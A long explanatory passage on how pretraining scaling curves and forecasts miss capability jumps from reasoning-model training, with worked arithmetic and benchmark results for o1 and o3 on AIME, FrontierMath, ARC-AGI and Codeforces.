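# New training methods as a source of capability jumps that pretraining scaling curves miss

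## Pretraining curves, reasoning models and what counts as a jump

From about 2018, developers improved language models mainly by training larger models on more text. Performance rose so regularly that researchers could fit curves to it and forecast how well the next model would perform from the computation its developer planned to use. In late 2024 and 2025, developers widely adopted another kind of training. OpenAI's o1 and o3, DeepSeek's R1 and similar models practiced on problems with checkable answers and learned by trial and error to reason at length before answering. They scored far higher than their predecessors on competition mathematics, abstract puzzles and coding, though the new training took little extra computation. If forecasts based on the older curves routinely miss such jumps, developers and governments that rely on them will encounter new abilities, including dangerous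 ones, earlier than they expect.

### Pretraining and its scaling law

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The model processes a very large body of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average, over all positions, of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss would be zero if the model always gave that token a probability of 1. To lower the loss, the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters after each batch of text. The parameters, or weights, are the billions of numbers that determine the model's output.

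Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. Pretraining takes about six operations per parameter per token, so pretraining a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes C ≈ 6ND FLOP. For 29 billion parameters and 570 billion tokens, that is roughly 10^23 FLOP.

Researchers commonly write the final loss as

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model and the data, because nobody can fully predict text. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as the data grow. On a fixed budget a larger model leaves fewer tokens to train on, so one particular split gives the lowest loss. At that split αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. The two terms therefore stay in constant proportion, and both fall with the same power of compute. As Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) set out in *Small-Scale Experiments*,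 the formula then reduces to one in compute alone:

L(C) = E + a·C^(−b), with b = αβ/(α + β)

This is the pretraining scaling curve, and its exponent is small. The best-known estimates come from a 2022 study in which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, including Chinchilla. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed part of the study's data from a published figure, found that the original fitting software had stopped too early, and estimated E = 1.82, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. Those values make the exponent b about 0.178. Increasing compute tenfold, from 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP, then lowers the loss only from about 2.03 to about 1.96. The geometric average of the probability that the model gives the correct next token rises from about 13% to about 14%. Loss also falls slowly in an older fit, which the teaching review *Deep Learning for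 Physicists* (2026) reproduces. In that fit, doubling the number of parameters cuts the loss by about 5%, and halving the loss takes some 10,000 times as many parameters.

Careful researchers can forecast even these small changes. Marin, an open model-building project, trained a series of models named Delphi, using from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP, and registered a forecast of the largest model's loss in advance. According to Marin's model card *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the forecast came within 0.2% of the result and needed 300 times less compute than the run itself. Forecasts depend heavily on this care. Lourie, Cho and their co-authors saw no scaling law when they tried only 4 combinations of training settings for each small model, but got an accurate one with 256.

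### From loss to benchmark score

Few people care about loss for its own sake. They want to know how a model will do on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a score, and that takes a second curve from loss to score. It usually has the shape of an S:

score = 1/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

L₀ is the loss at which the model gets half the problems right, and k sets how steep the curve is. When the loss is well above L₀, the score is near zero, or near chance on a multiple-choice test. As the loss falls past L₀, the score climbs quickly and then levels off near 100%.

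Much of the trouble comes from the flat bottom of the S, because small models that all score about zero don't show where the climb begins. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) fitted both curves to the smaller Delphi models, measuring loss as the number of bits needed per byte of worked solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. The forecast for the larger models was practically a flat line at zero, which was 16 to 24 percentage points too low for the largest. Fits that predict score directly from model size, without using loss, can err just as badly in the other direction. One such fit, based on the two smallest members of a model family, predicted that the largest member would score close to 100% on a mathematics competition where it scored 12%.

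The steepness of the curve is a separate problem. Suppose a benchmark score rises from 10% to 90% while the loss falls by 0.1. Near the middle of the rise, an error of 0.01 in the predicted loss, about half a percent, moves the predicted score by 11 points. Van Adrichem and colleagues had this problem when they used stronger outside models to estimate the S-curve. The curve then fitted well, but the largest Delphi model was close to its steepest part, so small errors in the predicted loss became large errors in the predicted score.

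Many tasks do not follow a smooth curve. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 (39%). On the others, scores were noisy, showed no trend, fell as the loss improved, or stayed flat and then rose suddenly. Changing the text used to measure the loss could reverse which of two training corpora looked better.

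*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) tested two ways of forecasting scores on models trained with more than 6 × 10^21 FLOP. Predicting scores directly from compute worked better than predicting loss first and then converting it to a score, even where the two-step fits more closely matched the data they were fitted to. But a direct fit also needs some models that score above the floor. van Adrichem and colleagues address this by showing weak models part of a solution, so that they score above zero, and extrapolating from how much help each model needs. Their best version used models of at most 10^20 FLOP to forecast the 10^23 FLOP model's score to within 3 points, while a standard fit missed by 13. The second step, from loss to score, can therefore be improved, but it is still much less reliable than the first, and its errors carry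 over into score forecasts.

### One round of reinforcement learning

Post-training covers every change to the model's weights after pretraining. Some of it is further text prediction on well-chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, another form of post-training, the model produces its own outputs, each output receives a numerical reward, and the algorithm makes highly rewarded outputs more likely. The rewards are "verifiable" when a program can check the answer.

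Suppose a model is asked how many positive whole numbers below 1,000 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. The answer on file is 400. The model writes eight attempts, which differ because it draws each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns. Three attempts end in 400. Four end in 301 because they subtract the 499 multiples of 2 and the 199 multiples of 5 from 999, which removes the multiples of 10 twice. One runs on without giving an answer. The checking program gives each correct attempt a 1 and the other five a 0, for an average of 0.375.

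A common version of the method subtracts that average from each reward, leaving +0.625 for a correct attempt and −0.375 for a failed one. It then adjusts the weights to make the tokens of correct attempts slightly more probable and those of failed attempts slightly less probable, in proportion to those numbers. Afterwards, the model is a little more likely to add the 99 multiples of 10 back in on a similar problem. The process repeats over many thousands of problems.

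According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the reward in DeepSeek-R1's training depended only on the final answer, so a faulty argument that happened to end in 400 would earn as much as a sound one. If all eight attempts fail, or all succeed, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore depends on problems that the model solves some of the time, in fields where answers are easy to check, which is why mathematics and programming came first.

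### Inference compute

R1 learned to write at length without being directly told to, because longer chains of thought more often ended in the right answer. Longer reasoning takes more inference compute, the computation used in answering, which is about two operations per parameter for every token read or written. A model with 29 billion parameters uses about 3 × 10^13 FLOP to write a 500-token reply and forty times as much to write 20,000 tokens of reasoning. Earlier models could also write more when asked, but according to Epoch AI, systems like the original GPT-4 gained less and less from thinking longer, and reinforcement learning made the extra length worthwhile.

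Developers can also use inference compute for repeated attempts. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries, so pass@1 is the ordinary score. The pretraining scaling law has no term for inference compute. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) points out that the classic recipes optimise for a model that its developer trains once and queries once.

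### What counts as a jump

A jump is a result that lies above what the earlier trend gives for the same date, or for the same training compute, by more than the trend's usual scatter. Against the calendar, its size has a natural unit, years of earlier progress:

size in years = (new record − last record) / (old yearly rate) − years since the last record

AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, measures a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a measure that stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by 2 units a year, and reaches 800 with a new development. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, but five years had passed, so the jump is worth 95 years. When progress is measured against compute instead of time, the corresponding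 unit is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which pretraining compute would have had to grow to give the same improvement.

Whether a gain counts as a jump depends partly on the scale used to measure it. Percentage scores follow an S-curve as loss falls, so a steady fall in loss can produce a sudden rise in score. A jump on one benchmark may therefore be only the steep part of its curve.

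The pace of progress after a jump matters as much as the jump's size. Suppose a score has been rising by 5 points a year. If a new method adds 15 points at once and progress then continues at 5 a year, the result is a level shift. The field stays three years ahead of the old trend, and old forecasts need only a single correction. If instead the pace doubles to 10 points a year, the result is a slope change. The field is just 5 points ahead after one year, but the gap keeps widening, and any forecast at the old pace gets worse with time. Both can happen at once. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) reports that the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft jumped 19 years ahead of the trend when it set its airspeed record in 1956, and that the average yearly gain went from 16 to 129 miles per hour. Grace (2020), a primary author of that investigation, thinks the visible leap is often just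 the start of a faster trend. One or two results after the break are too few to tell a level shift from a slope change, and AI Impacts generally accepts a faster trend only at its third point.

AI Impacts sets a stricter standard for a technological discontinuity than the definition of a jump given above. It calls a development "substantial" if it brings at least ten years of progress at once, "large" if it brings at least a hundred, and "robust" only if it clearly departs from a well-formed trend. Ten years is a lot in a fast-moving field. AlexNet, the neural network whose 2012 win in an image-recognition contest set off the modern boom in deep learning, fell short of it when AI Impacts compared it with the two preceding years of the contest. On a benchmark that has been rising by 10 points a year, the whole scale from 0 to 100 covers only ten years of progress, so hardly any result could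 qualify. A leap of 35 points half a year after the last record would be three years ahead of the trend, which is enough to ruin most forecasts but too little for AI Impacts to record as a discontinuity.

The assumed shape of the old trend can matter even more than the threshold. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships shows eleven discontinuities of more than ten years between 1637 and 1876 against a linear or exponential trend, but none against a hyperbolic one, whose growth rate keeps rising. Whether there was a jump therefore depends on the choice of measure, old trend and threshold.

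### Two kinds of forecast

A compute-anchored forecast uses a fitted curve to predict capability from the training compute that developers will probably have. A time-trend forecast extends the trend in past scores over time, regardless of what caused the progress. The two can look identical while compute grows at a steady rate. But if developers stopped building larger models next year, a compute-anchored forecast would flatten at once, while a time-trend forecast would keep rising until disappointing results lowered it.

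Either kind can predict a jump, register it when it arrives, or confirm it later. Predicting a jump means stating its rough size and date beforehand, as Marin did for the loss of its largest model, though that loss was quite unsurprising. A measure registers a jump if the first new models already stand out from the trend on it. The obvious candidates are broad measures, such as Epoch AI's index of general capability or the evaluation group METR's estimate of the length of task a model can handle. Confirming a jump takes enough results to show that a trend with a break fits better than one without. The evidence is strongest at this stage, but it is also easiest to mistake for prediction, because a curve refitted after the jump will pass through the new points even if nobody could have drawn it beforehand.

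## Why a compute curve may not see a new training method

A compute-anchored forecast uses constants estimated from existing models. The argument that such forecasts will sometimes miss a jump has three premises: the constants describe only models made by the methods in the data, a new method changes the relation between compute and score, and important methods arrive unevenly. Few people dispute the first two, so most of the disagreement is about how unevenly important methods arrive.

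### How a new method changes the curve

The clearest evidence that a compute curve holds only for the method it was fitted to comes from a comparison of two network designs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, and small LSTMs, an older design that transformers replaced after 2017. The transformers' loss fell faster as compute grew. They needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTMs to reach a loose target for the loss, and 29 times less to reach a stricter one. A forecast based on even a perfect LSTM curve would therefore have underestimated the field's best model, by a margin that widened as training runs grew.

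Gundlach and colleagues write the compute-equivalent gain as a function of scale, f(C), so the new method needs only C/f(C) compute to match the old one at compute C. When f is constant, the new method shifts the whole curve to the left. *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the example of an innovation that doubles efficiency, so a model that solves 40% of some set of coding tasks costs $5 million instead of $10 million. When f grows with C, as it did for transformers, the curve also becomes steeper.

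Reasoning training also added a new quantity to scale up, which Amodei calls a shift of paradigm. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, o1 improved on GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, without using a lot more training compute. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that the first reasoning models took roughly 1.01 times as much total training compute as the pretrained models they started from. He attributes most of the gain to chains of thought about 30 times longer. On a graph of score against training compute, o1 would therefore be almost directly above GPT-4o. The old curve covers only the case in which reinforcement learning compute and inference compute are small, but o1's score depends on both, as well as on pretraining compute.

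Forecasters can allow for improving methods by multiplying training compute by an efficiency factor that grows each year and entering the product, called effective compute, into the old curve. Such a forecast fails only when methods improve faster or slower than the allowance, but nobody knows the right allowance very well. Amodei cites a 2020 estimate that efficiency grew by a factor of 1.68 a year and guesses that the figure had since risen to about 4. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about 10, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. It also notes that existing estimates don't fully capture improvements in post-training, because developers publish too little about how much compute post-training takes. The allowance is therefore least reliable for the kind of innovation that produced the reasoning models.

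The allowance also determines how large a surprise a new method can be. If a method multiplies efficiency by m, and methods normally multiply it by g each year, then

size of the jump in years = log m / log g

A single new method stands out less when the field's methods normally improve quickly. A tenfold improvement equals 4.4 years of normal progress if methods improve by a factor of 1.68 a year, 1.7 years if they improve by a factor of 4, and one year if they improve by a factor of 10.

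### Many small innovations

Economists who study innovation have reason to expect smooth progress. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness?*, Robin Hanson cites a large literature finding that most of the value of innovation usually comes from many small advances. Suppose equally large innovations arrive at random, averaging n a year. The yearly total then typically differs from its average by 1/√n of that average. With 100 innovations a year, the difference is 10%, which few forecasters would notice. With an average of one every four years, most years bring nothing and an occasional year brings four times the average.

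Amodei's description of the field lies between these cases. He says frontier companies often find improvements of about 1.2 times, sometimes of about 2 times and once in a while of about 10 times. On a logarithmic scale, one tenfold improvement equals more than twelve of the 1.2-times improvements. A forecast with a correct average allowance for such improvements would therefore get the long-run pace right, but it would be slightly too high in quiet years and much too low when a big method arrives. A forecast with no allowance would be too low, because developers mostly adopt methods that work better.

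Measurements by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a few large innovations account for most of the progress, at least in pretraining. They removed or replaced individual components of a small transformer, and most of the changes affected compute efficiency by less than a factor of two. Moving from an LSTM to a modern transformer improved efficiency 7.9 times at that small scale, although the separately measured gains multiply to 21.7. When they extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute, the transformer and the Chinchilla study's better split between model size and amount of text together made up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

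But both of these innovations become more valuable as compute grows, which helps keep the trend smooth. Transformers were only moderately better than LSTMs at small scale and became hugely better over years of larger training runs. A rare invention can therefore yield steady measured progress if developers scale up steadily. *The least understood driver of AI progress* also notes a serious weakness in the evidence: the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP (10^17 for LSTMs), but the conclusion concerns 10^23.

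If the result holds, it is also a problem for effective compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that the conventional formula, capability = A × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute, assumes that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale. In an extreme alternative, better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough compute to use them. A large improvement in algorithms would then have little effect until the hardware caught up, and the gain in capability would be spread over several years.

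### Slow starts and strong base models

New methods also tend to start small. Early versions are often no better than what they replace, and developers need time to scale them up, so a forecaster might see the change coming. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, offer a mathematical version of this idea. They model METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task (in human expert time) at which a model succeeds half the time, as

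horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base and reasoning each follow an S-curve over time, and the γs are constants. The paper proves that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially until the first one reaches its midpoint, grows at a declining rate until the last one reaches its midpoint, and then levels off. Progress that arrives in separate waves can therefore look like a single exponential trend, with each new method taking over as the previous one slows. However, the proof depends on even spacing, and real inventions don't arrive at regular intervals.

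The slow start was also much shorter for reasoning models than for the transformer, at least as seen from outside the laboratories. OpenAI had reportedly worked on them since 2023, but the public first saw one, o1-preview, in September 2024. Scaling up was quick because the sums involved were small. Amodei wrote that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million on this stage was enough for huge gains. Reasoning training did start small and grow step by step, but the steps took months, whereas another factor of ten in pretraining may take years of building data centres.

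Another objection is that reasoning training, though powerful, depends on pretraining. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model already does some of the time, and Amodei says that several companies could make good reasoning models in early 2025 as long as they started from a strong pretrained model. If pretraining limits what reasoning training can achieve, a pretraining curve still contains most of what a forecaster needs.

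Under Ge and colleagues' formula, if reasoning training multiplies every base model's capability by the same factor, the old curve moves up on a logarithmic scale and keeps its slope. A forecaster who has seen one reasoning model can then correct the curve once and keep using it. If stronger base models gain more, the curve becomes steeper, and increasing the size of pretraining runs raises capability more than before.

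The old curve could not have predicted the size of the gain in either case. Knowing the limit on a model's ability tells a forecaster little about how much of that ability developers have already drawn out. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI used one base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that for 18 months all its gains came from post-training and more reinforcement learning. If that is right, pretraining compute stayed constant while scores rose, and a pretraining curve would have predicted no improvement. The objection is a good reason to include pretraining in a forecast, but it doesn't justify relying on pretraining alone.

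### The catch-up argument

If reasoning training improved so fast because it started so small, the fast phase should end. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*, published in May 2025, argues this from compute growth. OpenAI said it trained o3 with ten times as much compute as o1, almost certainly meaning reasoning compute, and it released o3 only about four months after o1. Total frontier training compute was growing about fourfold a year. Once reasoning training takes up a large part of the largest training runs, it cannot keep growing tenfold every few months, and its growth must slow to about fourfold a year.

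The date depends on where reasoning compute starts. Let s be its initial share of pretraining compute, and let the two grow by factors of r and p a year. They become equal after

t = log(1/s) / (log r − log p) years

Suppose that the starting share s is 1%, that reasoning compute grows tenfold every four months (r = 1,000) and that pretraining compute grows fourfold a year (p = 4). Reasoning compute then gains on pretraining compute by a factor of 250 a year, so it makes up the factor of 100 between them in ten months. The catch-up would take seven months if reasoning compute grew tenfold every three months, and thirteen if it did so every five. With the original growth rates, it would take three and a half months from a starting share of 20% and twenty months from 0.01%.

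Public figures for the share vary almost as widely. Epoch AI put the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek-R1 at about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 20% of the compute DeepSeek had used to pretrain the base model. But that is only about 0.6% of 10^26 FLOP, a level the industry's largest training runs had already exceeded. Reinforcement learning used less than 1% as much compute as pretraining the base model for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, and less than 0.01% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. Both had first learned from the written reasoning of other companies' models, so these figures leave out the work those companies had done.

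In the ten-month example, reasoning compute grows about 316-fold before it catches up with pretraining compute. At 4 times a year, another 316-fold increase would take a little over four years. Ord looks at the same change in terms of total training compute. If pretraining uses 1 unit, a tenfold increase that takes reasoning compute from 1% to 10% of pretraining raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 units, or by about 9%. Once the two are equal, a tenfold increase in reasoning compute raises the total from 2 units to 11, or 5.5 times.

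The arithmetic is sound, but the growth rate was estimated from a single step, from o1 to o3, and Epoch AI had to infer from an OpenAI chart which kind of compute the company meant. Epoch AI also describes ways the conclusion could be wrong. Developers might run out of suitable problems before they run out of compute, which would make the slowdown come sooner. Or better data and algorithms might have produced much of the progress, in which case scores could keep rising quickly after compute growth slowed.

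### Who expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027

Epoch AI thought that growth in reasoning compute could slow within about a year of May 2025. If the leading models then used about as much reasoning compute as R1, and that amount kept growing tenfold every three to five months, it would reach the frontier of total training compute by 2026. Epoch AI said only that progress in reasoning models might slow after that.

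Ord was more definite in October 2025. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July suggested that the company was already using about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. By Ord's reckoning, reinforcement learning compute could grow perhaps another tenfold beyond GPT-5 before further growth would greatly increase total training compute. At the earlier rate, that tenfold increase would have taken until early 2026. Ord estimated that developers had already increased reinforcement learning compute about a millionfold while at most doubling total training compute, and that another millionfold increase would multiply the total by a million.

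Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* disputes part of this. There is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and developers have probably made it much more efficient since o1 and o3. A developer that needs less compute for the same gain can keep improving its models even when its compute budget grows more slowly.

Ge and colleagues reached an even stronger forecast from the shape of their S-curves. Their fit, published in February 2026, put the midpoint of base capability in November 2024 and that of reasoning in June 2026. Their projection matches METR's exponential trend until about July 2026, then flattens unless another breakthrough arrives. This is weaker evidence than the compute argument because they chose curves that always level off, fitted them to 15 models, and had no later models to test the result. They say that the plateau is built into the model,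 which they offer as a plausible alternative to exponential growth.

### Four predictions

These arguments lead to four different accounts of what the reasoning models changed, and later results can tell them apart.

The new training may have produced a level shift. If its main effect was to make long chains of thought useful, developers could get most of the gain the first time they applied it, and later reasoning models would improve only at the old pace.

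The catch-up argument instead predicts a temporary steep slope. Suppose each tenfold increase in reasoning compute adds as much progress as six months at the old pace. During the ten months of catching up, reasoning compute grows by 2.5 factors of ten, which adds 15 months of progress to the ordinary ten, so the field moves at 2.5 times its old pace. Afterwards, reasoning compute grows by only 0.6 factors of ten a year, which adds less than four months of progress a year, so the pace falls to about 1.3 times the old one. The result would then look much like a level shift, and we could tell the two apart only by looking at models released during the catch-up.

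A lasting steeper slope would mean that something other than the easy early growth in reasoning compute sustains progress. Reinforcement learning might keep becoming more efficient, or reasoning models might produce good training data for their successors. Progress would then stay fast well after reasoning compute had caught up. Until then, a temporary steeper slope looks exactly the same as a lasting one, so fast progress in 2025 is poor evidence for a permanent change.

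The last prediction concerns which tasks improve, and it can hold together with any of the others. Because reinforcement learning depends on checkable answers, Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* expected rapid gains in mathematics and programming and much slower ones in work such as video editing, where judging each decision is expensive and the relevant skill is hardly written down anywhere. Testing this takes separate scores for separate fields. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for instance, models a score as

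score = σ(α × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is the standard S-curve and α sets its steepness for each benchmark. Every model has a single capability number for all benchmarks. If reasoning training helps mainly with checkable tasks, no single number can describe its effect, and an index built mostly from mathematics and coding tests will overstate how far models have improved elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* attaches this very caution to its own measurements, since tasks that are harder to verify may not have sped up as much.

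## The jump in scores on mathematics, puzzles and coding

The first public evidence of the jump came on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and published scores for the stronger o1, which followed in December. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December and released a different version of that model on 16 April 2025. Most of the big gains were on tests with checkable answers.

### Competition and research mathematics

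The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest for strong high-school students. It has 15 problems, the later ones much harder than the first, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The first problem of one 2024 paper is about a 9-kilometre walk with a coffee stop. At a walking speed of s kilometres per hour the outing takes 4 hours, including the stop, and at s + 2 it takes 2 hours and 24 minutes. Contestants have to find how many minutes it takes at s + ½. The difference of 1.6 hours gives s = 2.5, so the stop lasts 24 minutes and the answer is 204.

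OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the 2024 AIME problems in a single attempt, o1-preview 44.6% and o1 74.4%. When OpenAI let each model try every problem 64 times and counted its most common answer, GPT-4o's score rose to 13.4% and o1's to 83.3%. The main text of the announcement gives GPT-4o 12%, which matches neither figure in the appendix. With 64 times as much inference compute, GPT-4o solved about 0.6 more problems per exam, whereas o1 solved almost ten more than GPT-4o when each had one attempt. Majority voting is a weak way to use inference compute, though, because it helps only when the right answer is already the most common one.

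Progress within the new method was smooth. In OpenAI's plots, o1's AIME accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, whether the compute went to more reinforcement learning or to longer thinking. Someone with those plots could probably have forecast o1's score quite well, but outsiders first saw them on the day o1-preview came out.

The apparent size of the jump also depends on how hard the problems are. If all AIME problems were equally hard, going from 9.3% to 74.4% would mean a 28-fold increase in the odds of solving one. Another 28-fold increase would raise the score to 98.8%, only 24 points more. The same improvement can therefore look nearly three times as large when it falls in the middle of a test's range. But AIME problems get harder from the first to the fifteenth, which makes scores rise more gradually as a model improves, so a narrow band of difficulty is unlikely to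 explain most of a 65-point gain.

OpenAI's announcement has no AIME scores for models older than GPT-4o, so there is no earlier yearly rate to compare with. Suppose scores had risen from zero to GPT-4o's 9.3% in one year. The 65-point gain from GPT-4o to o1 would then put o1 seven years ahead of that trend, minus the few months between the two models.

Contamination may also have raised o1's score. The 2024 problems and their solutions had been online since February of that year, and o1's training data may have included some of them. New contests are a better check. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in mid-2025, on problems that were new that summer (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*). Those results don't confirm o1's exact score, but they can't be explained by memorised solutions.

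FrontierMath is much harder. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes it as a set of original problems that typically take a specialist several hours each. The model can run Python code while it works, and a program checks its final answer. One published sample requires a polynomial p of degree 19, with several conditions on its coefficients, for which the equation p(x) = p(y) splits into at least three curves that are not all straight lines. The answer is p(19), a 25-digit number that is nearly impossible to guess. However, the problems vary a lot in difficulty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* explains that the first three tiers run from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones for advanced graduate students, and a model can score 25% without solving any of the hardest problems.

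When Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, the best score was 2%. A month later OpenAI announced about 25% for o3. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, was shocked and expected o3 to easily win gold at the Olympiad. The essay describes this as an overreaction in hindsight. The much smaller o3-mini, at its high setting, scored 20% with eight tries at each problem and 32% with a Python tool, so extra attempts or tools might explain much of o3's 25%.

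### The preview and the released o3

On 18 April 2025, two days after the public release of o3, Epoch AI published its own result for the model, about 10%. Dataconomy (2025) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, had attributed the score above 25% to "aggressive" use of inference compute, and that OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure in line with Epoch AI's. Epoch AI, quoted in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, suggested that the gap might also exist because OpenAI may have used an older set of 180 problems, whereas Epoch AI used 290. The models also differed. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released version more for speed and real-world use.

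In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI also acknowledged that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the FrontierMath problems, owned them and had access to their solutions, except for a 50-problem holdout set that Epoch AI was still finalising. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material, but nobody outside the company can check whether it did. Still, if o3 had memorised the solutions, it wouldn't have needed large amounts of inference compute to reproduce them, and the released version would hardly have scored as low as 10%.

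The timing of the gains depends on which version of o3 is counted. The best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI, almost exactly what the median forecaster had expected. If the preview's 25% counts, the record rises by some 23 points within weeks and then by about 16 over the next year. If only the released model's 10% counts, the record rises by just 8 points by April 2025 and then by some 31 in the remaining eight months. The 10% is the better guide to what an ordinary user could get from o3, while the 25% reflects what OpenAI could already get out of its own system in December 2024.

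All of these percentages come from the original version of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of its problems because they contained errors. If no model could score on a faulty problem, the highest possible score on the original version was about 58%. The errors affected every model, so they don't explain the rise from 2%, but they make 40.7% look less impressive than it was.

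### Abstract puzzles

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles that people find easy. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and the model must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. One public training puzzle has green lines on a black background, and the rule is to turn a black area yellow if the green lines completely enclose it. An answer counts only if every cell is right.

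The nonprofit ARC Prize runs the test and keeps 100 puzzles unpublished for scoring. It published its figures for general-purpose models in *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) and *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025).

| Model and setting | Result published | Score on the unpublished puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | September 2024 | 5% |
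| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | September 2024 | 14% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 18% |
| o3 preview, 6 attempts per puzzle | December 2024 | 75.7% |
| o3 preview, 1,024 attempts per puzzle | December 2024 | 87.5% |
| Released o3, low effort | April 2025 | 41% |
| Released o3, medium effort | April 2025 | 53% |

Scores on this test did not jump until December 2024, so anyone watching it alone in September would have missed the new method. o1-preview scored nearly five times as high as GPT-4o on AIME, but on this test it was only four points ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a conventional model, and took more than ten times as long.

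ARC-AGI-1 has a longer history than the other tests, so its jump can be measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. ARC Prize gives GPT-3 a score of 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o 5% in 2024, or 1.25 points a year. At that rate, the o3 preview's 75.7% came 56 years early. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger ordinary model, scored 14%. Using that score instead of GPT-4o's raises the earlier rate to 3.5 points a year and reduces the jump to 17 years. Also replacing the preview's score with the released o3's 53% reduces it to about ten years.

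The lead shrinks further if any use of an ordinary model counts. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher, had GPT-4o write 2,048 small programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the example grids. ARC Prize reports that this method scored 43%. If 43% is the old record, the old rate is almost 11 points a year and the preview was less than three years ahead. ARC Prize also notes that brute-force search without any AI can solve at least half of the puzzles. The figure of 56 years therefore mainly measures how badly language models had done when they answered directly.

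Inference compute also complicates the comparison. The o3 preview generated roughly 56,000 tokens per attempt. At prices that ARC Prize later used as a stand-in, six attempts cost about $27 a puzzle and 1,024 attempts about $4,560, while people solved the puzzles for about $5 each. The 1,024-attempt run used 172 times as much compute as the six-attempt run but scored only 12 points higher. ARC Prize concluded that more compute could not have got GPT-4 to these scores. That seems fair as a claim about pretraining, since four years of much larger training runs had added only a few points. Greenblatt's result shows that extra inference compute could raise the older models' scores substantially, but even with 2,048 programs per puzzle, GPT-4o scored well below the o3 preview with six attempts.

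OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the public training puzzles. The scored puzzles were different, so the model could not have memorised their answers, but practice with the format may have helped. ARC Prize had no version without this training for comparison. The released o3 is only a partial check. OpenAI said it had not trained this version directly on the puzzles, but it was also a different model, with image input, tuning for chat and less inference compute. Any of these changes could explain the gap between 75.7% and 53%.

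At high effort, the released o3 answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize left this result off its leaderboard because the model tended to finish the easier puzzles first. The jump on the first test did not carry over to ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format, where the released o3 scored below 3% at both low and medium effort.

### Coding contests and software repairs

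Codeforces is a website for programming contests. Contestants write programs that must give the right output on hidden test cases, and the site rates contestants and problems. One of its easiest problems, rated 800, gives the weight of a watermelon in whole kilograms, and the program must decide whether two people can split it into two parts that each weigh an even number of kilograms. They can if the weight is even and greater than 2.

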